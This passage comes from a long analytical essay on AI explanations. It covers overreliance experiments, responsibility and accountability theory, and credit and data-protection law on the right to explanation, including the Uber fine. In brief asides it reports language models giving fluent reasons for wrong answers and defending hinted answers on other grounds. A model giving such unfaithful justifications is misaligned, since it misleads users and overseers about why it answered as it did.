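where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23. The combination gained where people were the stronger partner and lost where the AI was. This is what one would expect if people struggle to tell when the machine is right, since every good recommendation they reject pulls the team below the machine's own level.

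Most of those systems were older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. The results were similar. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of those without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison.

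Working with an AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it didn't. This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but it is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues had also criticised the comparison with working alone. When the AI is better at the task than the person, an explanation can produce this gain just by making people agree with the AI more. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and the pair outperforming the better of the two.

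### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model's fluent reasons for a wrong answer resemble the arguments Bansal's researchers wrote for the logic questions. Users also often have no separate recommendation to weigh, because the answer and the reasons arrive in the same text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that researchers had altered to include plausible false information. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who relied on it too much tended not to read the task carefully, kept going back to the model and copied whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. Those who relied on it least made sure they understood the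 task and looked closely at particular passages.

Some researchers now generate explanations of a model's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, compares the usual explanation, which relates the evidence to the verdict, with one that relates the evidence to the model's uncertainty. It cites earlier work in which pointing out inconsistencies helped reduce overreliance. Explaining uncertainty is promising because it gives readers a reason to look again at particular evidence. But these explanations can be as unfaithful as explanations of the verdict, and Bansal's experiment suggests that people who become suspicious may still not find the right answer.

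### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why so many experiments found no benefit. People can accept the advice, do the task themselves, or check the advice, and they choose by weighing effort against reward. In simplified form, a person checks when

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (cost of a mistake) > effort of checking

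An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the system's answer easier to check. In many earlier experiments, the explanations hardly made checking easier. Someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gets little help from a list of estimates for each ingredient, because checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the total themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. On harder ones, people who got explanations accepted wrong answers less often than people who got only the answers. The effect was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In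 the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow.

This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. But mazes are a favourable case, because anyone can check a proposed route by following it to the end. A clinician who sees a heat map highlight a bone learns what the model used, but still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. In the terms used earlier for MYCIN, the heat map explains the model's answer but, unlike the route, doesn't justify it. For most loans, diagnoses and crime forecasts, no explanation can be checked as conclusively as a maze route.

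The experiments suggest that explanations help when the task is hard but checking the explanation is easy, and when the reader knows enough to recognise a mistake and has the time and a reason to look for one. Forming an opinion first also seems to help, as does a warning from the system that a case is unusual. Explanations tend to do harm when they present only the case for the recommended answer, or add so much detail that people overlook the facts. A wartime operator with seconds to decide meets few of the conditions that help. These are inferences from different tasks, and nobody has tested all the conditions in one experiment.

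People's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a design. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them wait for the explanation. These designs reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct advice more often. Participants did best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

### Explanations and the decision to appeal

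In most of the experiments so far, the people reading explanations were using the system's advice. An explanation may affect a person subject to the decision differently. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, reports a study by University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest got no explanation.

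Participants rated everything on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants feeling that they were treated with respect.

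Explanations benefit people who lose a case. These people care a great deal about whether the procedure was fair, and a court owes them respect whatever the outcome. An explanation that persuades someone not to pursue a hopeless appeal also saves that person money and distress.

But appeals are also how courts correct their mistakes. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. An explanation that makes everyone a fifth less likely to appeal prevents eight hopeless appeals but leaves two more wrong rulings in place. It would be clearly beneficial only if it discouraged only the people whom the court had judged correctly.

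Explanations seem to reduce the intention to appeal mainly by increasing trust, not by helping people assess the case better. A general description of how the AI worked lowered that intention almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation, although a general description doesn't show whether a particular ruling was right. In the credit experiment, people who knew more about the algorithm's workings were more confident but judged its decisions less accurately, and losing parties in court could make the same mistake. A court or company that chose its explanations by how far they reduced complaints would favor the most reassuring ones, whether or not its decisions were good.

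On this evidence, the danger is more serious than the benefit, but the participants only imagined losing and might act differently if they really lost. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes had affected the people whose cases went through them. A better experiment would include errors in some of the rulings and test whether explanations make people more likely to appeal against those rulings and less likely to appeal against the rest.

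## What accountability needs besides an explanation

A person who appeals against a ruling asks for more than the judge's reasons. A second court can question how the first one reached the ruling and can overturn it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship of this kind between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, the body that the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

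Bovens wanted to find out whether European institutions were accountable, so he needed a definition narrow enough to test them against. He doesn't count publishing information as accountability, because there may be nobody who has to examine it. He also thinks the actor must face possible consequences, or it is only engaged in the "non-committal provision of information". These consequences can be informal, such as pressure on a minister to resign, and someone other than the forum judging the actor may impose them. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone, for example, may still get people compensation.

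Suppose the bank from the earlier example refuses an applicant partly because of a late payment that was really another customer's, and gives her a perfectly faithful explanation of her score. The explanation supplies only some of what Bovens requires:

| Part of accountability | What she needs | What the explanation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or company that has to answer | Nothing, because it lists features and not people |
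| Forum | A body that hears her complaint | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | A rule that obliges the bank to respond | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | Why the bank refused her, and why that was right | The first, in part |
| Questions | Someone who can ask where the late payment came from | A good idea of what to ask |
| Judgement | A finding on whether the bank acted properly | Some evidence |
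| Consequences | A corrected file, a new decision or compensation | Nothing |

The explanation is incomplete even as an account of what the bank did. It covers only how the model turned her file into a score. The bank also chose the model, set the threshold at 50 and trusted the data supplier, and no method for explaining models describes those decisions.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is not challenging the model itself. Like Rudin's similar argument, this holds for surrogates but not for counterfactuals. Leonelli also points out that such explanations don't show who is responsible for the reasoning, and proposes instead a network of probabilities that experts write down in advance, for example to link income and residence to a claim for benefits. A language model would only read the documents and fill in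 the facts. A claimant could then dispute a particular link, which an identifiable authority would have approved. But Leonelli admits that translating ordinary language into the network's fixed categories is still an unsolved problem, and a mistake there could also deprive someone of benefits.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

A forum may have every power it needs and still find nobody it can fairly blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will make this common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

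1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. If it behaves as specified, the operator controls it and answers for the results. If it doesn't, the maker answers.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
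4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over its particular actions, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

In one of his examples, the elevators in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will become as short as possible in the long run, but could not have predicted this failure. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

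The claim that nobody can predict a learning machine is most convincing for systems like these elevators, which keep learning while in use and have to make mistakes to learn. A bank can instead fix its model's weights before using it, then test the same model that will make the decisions. Tests don't reveal every error, and Matthias adds that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of elevators working almost perfectly, is no guarantee about a particular case. But people are often responsible for harms that they could foresee only in general terms. A driver with worn brakes knows that he may hit someone, though not whom, and a bank that uses a scoring model knows that it will wrongly refuse some customers, though not which ones.

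Nobody is forced to install a learning elevator, either, and a building manager who installs one knowing that it will make unpredictable mistakes can answer for that choice. Matthias addresses this reply only in footnotes. He accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He also writes that society as a whole decides to accept the risk of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. But a particular hospital would have decided to use that program, and a forum can ask what the hospital's managers knew, how they tested the program and what else they could have used. For many loans, the bank could have used a readable model instead.

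Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a case that this reply doesn't cover, in which a company's software rejects a job applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. The developers and the company may have tested the software carefully and found no bias, since developers often have no data on protected characteristics and averages can hide a bias against a small group. The software may even be the least biased that anyone could build. It would then be unfair to blame these people for April's rejection. Yet unlike someone harmed by a natural disaster, she was wronged by a system that people built and used. Baum and colleagues think that she should be able to blame someone, and that the prospect of blame makes decision-makers more careful.

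This is the strongest version of the gap, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias describes because it includes only the harms that remain after everyone has taken proper care. Such harms also occur without learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener concludes that people must answer for any harm they cause if they had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault. With a self-driving car,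 many people meet this condition. In his example, Carol's software speeds up when the fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes only because of the combination, but both must answer for it.

Kiener is probably right about what decent people owe the victims, but he means something different by responsibility than Matthias and Baum's group, who ask whom it is fair to blame. Carol and Dan can avoid blame by showing that they were careful, and victims may gain little from hearing 20 people explain that they did their best. Carol and Dan's answers also fall short of accountability as Bovens defines it, unless someone can question the two of them and impose consequences.

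Bovens describes a more practical solution, in which a forum holds the organisation itself to account. This avoids what he calls the problem of many hands, that in large organisations it is often hard to tell who contributed what to a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) mentions strict liability, a legal rule that works this way. Under American product law, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a badly designed product, and nobody needs to find out how it chose the design. If a similar rule covered April's case, she would be compensated even if no individual deserved blame, and the company would have a reason to look harder for bias. She would still have nobody to be justly angry with, so the rule would close the accountability gap without giving her everything that Baum and colleagues want for her.

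### Arguments for requiring explanations

Strict liability makes explanations unnecessary, but many disputes depend on why someone made a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reviewed when American law requires people to explain themselves and found little consistency. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, while a jury never has to explain its verdict, partly because having to do so might lead jurors to favour popular decisions over legally correct ones.

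The content of a legal explanation varies much less. It must answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different results. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that one can usually answer these questions about an opaque model by running it on altered inputs, such as a different race for the applicant, so the company can keep the model secret.

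Doshi-Velez and colleagues are right to be optimistic about finding out whether changing a factor would have changed a decision, since that question has a definite answer if everything else in the file stays the same. Their optimism is less justified for identifying the main factors, because methods that rank features often disagree. They also acknowledge practical obstacles. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons years later, but a company has to plan ahead and store the data behind each decision. It also has to know in advance which factors will matter. If nobody recorded the applicants' ages, a court will struggle to find out whether the model inferred age from their shopping habits. A company may therefore have to collect sensitive data to prove that its model doesn't misuse it.

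According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society usually demands an explanation only when there is reason to suspect a mistake. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, shows why this can be too late. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the responsible federal agency. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and could learn their test result without realising that it was a reason to complain.

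Vredenburgh therefore defends a moral right to explanation, separate from any legal one. She bases it on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules that apply to them, plan their lives by those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This interest is especially strong when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, as courts, employers and welfare offices do. She illustrates a society without this right with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns the charge against him. She also quotes Sarah Bax, a teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a secret scoring model. Bax asked how the city could justify judging people "by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

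Vredenburgh argues that institutions should state their rules in general terms, give their reasons for them, and tell people what usually helps someone succeed under them. They would rarely have to trace how a model reached a particular decision, as LIME and SHAP try to do. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. The program credits her with $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights and classifies her as not entitled to the benefits. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake and contest the resulting debt. Because many people lack the time or knowledge to do this, Vredenburgh adds that they should have free expert help, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers.

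Vredenburgh's argument works well for a rule like this one, which was simple and only needed to be disclosed. It is harder to apply to a complex model, because a short statement of the model's rules may be wrong about the person who relies on it. Her answer depends on what is at stake. An institution that imposes serious harms may have to give up opaque methods if people can't learn how to comply with its rules, while a rougher explanation may be enough when it distributes benefits. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) rejects the right for most cases and most kinds of explanation. According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations are sometimes important but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh warns that explaining why someone lost their benefits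 can't restore them without an appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is equally useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal.

Baum and colleagues want to give the explanation to the person who makes the decision. They argue that companies should often leave the final choice to a human, who can then be directly responsible for it. But people are responsible only for what they were in a position to know. In the paper's example, software ranks a candidate called April last, although Herbert, the personnel manager, thinks highly of her. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether the software has picked up something he missed or is biased. If it gives him a reason, such as her lack of management experience, he can weigh that against what he knows and then fairly take the credit or the blame for his decision.

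For this to work, the software must have something that counts as a reason and must report that reason faithfully. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that a system's own reasons can sometimes properly explain its outputs. The evidence on whether explanations are faithful, and whether they help readers notice errors, is less encouraging. The clinicians who saw heat maps highlighting the wrong parts of an X-ray were still misled by the biased model. Herbert might likewise read the explanation and approve a biased ranking. He would then have met the formal conditions for blame, although the explanation had hardly improved his chance of noticing the error.

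### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

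Baum and colleagues mention a case in which a human supervised the machine. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the car was supposed to intervene in an emergency, and Baum and colleagues call her the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving and had done too little to keep operators attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

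The Uber case shows that having a human supervisor can make it easy to blame that person and overlook those who designed the job. It doesn't show that companies always shift blame onto innocent operators, because the operator was not blameless. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Uber could have known this. A forum should therefore ask whether the person had enough time, information and authority to overrule the machine, and who decided how much of each they would get. Baum and colleagues accept that there is sometimes too little time for a handover, and that a fully automated car might then be the better choice if it is clearly safer than human drivers.

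### Checking without explaining

Some of what a forum needs to know, it can find out without an explanation. Kroll, Huey and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), propose using cryptography to prove that an organisation followed a fixed procedure, even if it keeps the procedure secret. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a commitment c = H(program, r), where r is a secret random number and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This is like putting the program in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read it, but the organisation can't exchange it later, because a different program would not match c.
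2. For each decision, the organisation also commits to the person's data and the result. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that the committed program produces this result from these data without revealing the program.
3. Anyone can check the proof. If there is a dispute, a court can order the organisation to open the envelope.

This would help in a visa lottery, for example, where the losers want to know that officials didn't pick the winners themselves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider mathematical guarantees the best form of accountability where they are possible, but add that few problems are defined precisely enough. Such a proof shows that the bank treated the applicant by the same rule as everyone else. It doesn't show that the rule was fair, and it would be just as valid if the late payment in her file belonged to another customer. The method therefore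 protects people against secret exceptions and rule changes, but mistakes in the rules or the data need other remedies.

In medicine, patients mainly need to know whether a treatment works. London argued that doctors often rely on results they can verify but not explain, as with aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He wants developers to show in careful tests that a system is accurate at a specific task, and hospitals to use it only for that task. The body reviewing an accident can then ask whether anyone had tested the system on similar patients and whether the hospital used it as intended, both questions a doctor can answer without understanding the model.

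Test results describe many cases at once, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that such evidence can't settle who was to blame for a particular decision. A patient who dies after a wrong diagnosis may have been one of the 3 per cent for whom a good system fails, or the scanner may have been faulty. Her family would need an investigation to find out which. This matters less if the hospital has to compensate them either way, so test results work well alongside strict liability.

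### The charge of a double standard

London's argument implies that people sometimes demand more of machines than of drugs. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that people also demand more of machines than of one another. People expect a judge to explain a ruling by the facts and the law, not by her brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of this kind should be enough for machines too. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, mentions their claim and agrees that human abilities in this respect are "not too impressive".

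The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the classic evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they infer a likely cause from common ideas about why people choose things, which an outsider could do about as well.

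The shoppers behaved much like the language models that switched to a hinted answer and then defended it on other grounds. But a choice between identical stockings is an extreme case, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair. A loan officer who works through a written policy probably knows better why she refused someone. She may still be unaware that an applicant's accent influenced her, and her sincere explanation would then hide that influence.

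Defenders of the stricter demand on machines can reply that reasons do more than report causes. Müller argues that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal wants a justification. When a loan officer answers that the applicant missed a payment, she commits herself to that reason. Her manager can ask to see the record, other customers who missed payments can expect the same treatment, and she may lose her job if she made it up. An appeal court can overturn a judge's ruling because the stated reasons are bad, without knowing what went on in the judge's mind. A language model can also answer follow-up questions, but if its answers are false, only the people who chose to use it can face consequences.

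This reply justifies treating machines differently only where people do face questions and consequences. Jurors usually face neither, and an official whom nobody checks may be no more accountable than a program. Vredenburgh accordingly applies her right to explanation to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. The charge of a double standard is therefore fair against anyone who insists that a model reveal its inner workings but accepts any plausible story from a human. It is a weak objection to the demand that some person or organisation answer for what a model does.

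Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that machines' decisions are reproducible and free from social pressure, which could also justify asking more of machines than of people. An investigator can run the bank's model again on the same applicant with a different sex or postcode, but can't make a loan officer forget the applicant and decide again. Such tests are also more valuable for a model, because a faulty model can affect all the bank's customers, not just those a single prejudiced officer deals with. But the investigator needs the version of the model the bank used at the time and the data it had on the applicant. Unless someone can require the bank to keep both and hand them over, the bank can avoid the test by deleting them.

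## Loans, jobs and other consumer decisions

Whether a bank must keep its records and answer questions about its model depends on where the applicant lives. In the United States, the law started in the 1970s by requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. European law started by limiting fully automated decisions, and the EU's highest court confirmed only in 2025 that people can also demand an explanation of them.

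### The American refusal notice

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives the lender 30 days to notify her and prohibits uninformative reasons, such as that she did not score enough points. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, a legal requirement for faithfulness that predates LIME and SHAP by decades.

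The commentary requires little else. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived there too briefly or how long would have been enough. Lenders can also choose how to find the main reasons. For example, the commentary accepts comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison group can change which factors rank highest, so two honest lenders with the same model could send her different notices.

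The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, told lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which guidance only interprets. Applicants can sue lenders who ignore that duty.

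A rejected applicant's options depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, which the Federal Reserve has warned can serve as a proxy for unfair lending. If the lender bought the record from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of her file and dispute the entry, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If a landlord supplied the record directly, she can only ask the lender what kind of information it received. When a file contains another customer's late payment, the right to dispute it may help the applicant more than the reasons for the denial. But neither law requires the bank to reconsider after the agency corrects the file, so she may have to apply again.

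Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks there will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. That should include a landlord's record as well as an agency's. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

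Rejected job applicants generally get less explanation than rejected loan applicants. No federal law gives them a general right to reasons, and one applicant, Kyle Behm, learned the result of his hiring test from a friend. An employer that uses a background report from an outside agency does have to send the applicant a copy before rejecting them.

### The quarrel over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A firm may make them only if a law authorises them, they are necessary for a contract with the person, or the person has explicitly agreed. In the last two cases, the firm must let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask a firm for the data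 it holds on them and, if it makes such decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding.

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the law would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out which features matter most or whether minority applicants are less likely to get a loan.

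Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only the recital mentions an explanation of a decision that a firm has already taken. Legislators had considered putting similar words into the binding text and did not.
2. Articles 13 and 14 oblige firms to describe the "logic involved" when they collect the data. No decision exists at that point, so firms can only describe how the system works in general.
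3. Article 15 uses the same words, so it requires only the same general description.

The last step is the weakest, because people can also use Article 15 after a decision, when there is something specific to describe. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is hardly "meaningful" if it doesn't help someone use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed counterfactual explanations, which firms could offer whether or not the law required them.

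### Two judgments of the Court of Justice

*SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023) concerned whether Article 22 applies to a credit agency. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, while the agency that knew would have no obligation to her.

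*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The EU Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The agency has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she couldn't understand them.

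The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, the method Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed, although the ruling went against their argument about the law.

The judges ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the company's interest against the applicant's. The applicant may therefore never see the weights. A country may not decide in advance that trade secrets always prevail, as an Austrian law had more or less done.

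The judgment doesn't settle how much a firm must reveal about the individual case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required disclosure only of the weights a system gives its factors across all cases. The Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, who advised the judges, also wanted the reasons for the particular result. The hint in *Dun & Bradstreet* fits the Advocate General's view better, since weights for the whole population don't show how a change in one customer's data would have affected the result.

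### The new credit rules and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws add further rights. Member states had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages.

| Right | When it applies | Who has to answer | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A firm decides solely by automated means, with serious effects | Whoever takes that decision, which can include a scoring agency | An explanation, a human, and a chance to contest |
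| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation uses a high-risk system's output for a decision with serious adverse effects | The organisation that uses the system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

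For a refused borrower, the directive's most useful word is "involves", because it makes no difference whether an employee signed off on the decision. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that an employee took the final decision, and the customer then has to show that the lender drew strongly on the score. The directive requires the explanation to cover the "logic and risks" of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski considers this requirement far from clear. It could mean anything from a general description of the system to an account of the individual case.

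Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring. It matters more for other uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, school admissions and welfare benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems like these to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date of 2 August 2026 apparently did not change. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them appear to have been postponed too, so a rejected job applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

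None of these laws specifies a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties the AI Act seems to require. They started with estimates from ChatGPT and changed every one after checking the literature. SHAP got 5 both for naming only features that matter and for missing none, while LIME got 2 for each. A method that generates several counterfactuals also named only features that matter, but got 1 for stability because its random starting points can lead to different answers. A company might use these scores to choose a tool, but Sovrano and colleagues warn that they do not prove compliance. SHAP's high scores are also hard to reconcile with the proof that SHAP values can't reliably show how a model responds to a change.

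### What the Uber fine turned on

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerned work. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The complaints came from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled them because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

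The authority found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. But the French regulator CNIL, which received the complaints, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the main point was the "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, also objected in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that drivers had lost their accounts without warning and without a human reviewing the decision first. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a driver's low rating would not have replaced that review.

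Uber has stopped the practices but appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and maintains that its policies include human review, according to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the fine stands, companies will have a strong reason to have a person review such decisions. That helps drivers only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the system, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that a hurried reviewer often won't disagree. The drivers do not receive the money from the fine and have to claim any lost income separately.

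The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks.

### What it takes to overturn a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation will rarely be enough for a refused applicant to overturn the decision. Researchers have mostly developed counterfactual explanations for people who accept the bank's judgement and want to do better next time. An applicant who thinks the bank is wrong about her needs to prove that it made a mistake.

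They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has settled how much risk to accept. By its own standards it should then

lend if p(x) > t

where x stands for the applicant's true circumstances, p(x) for the probability that a person in those circumstances repays, and t for the bank's threshold. What the bank actually does is

lend if m(f) > t

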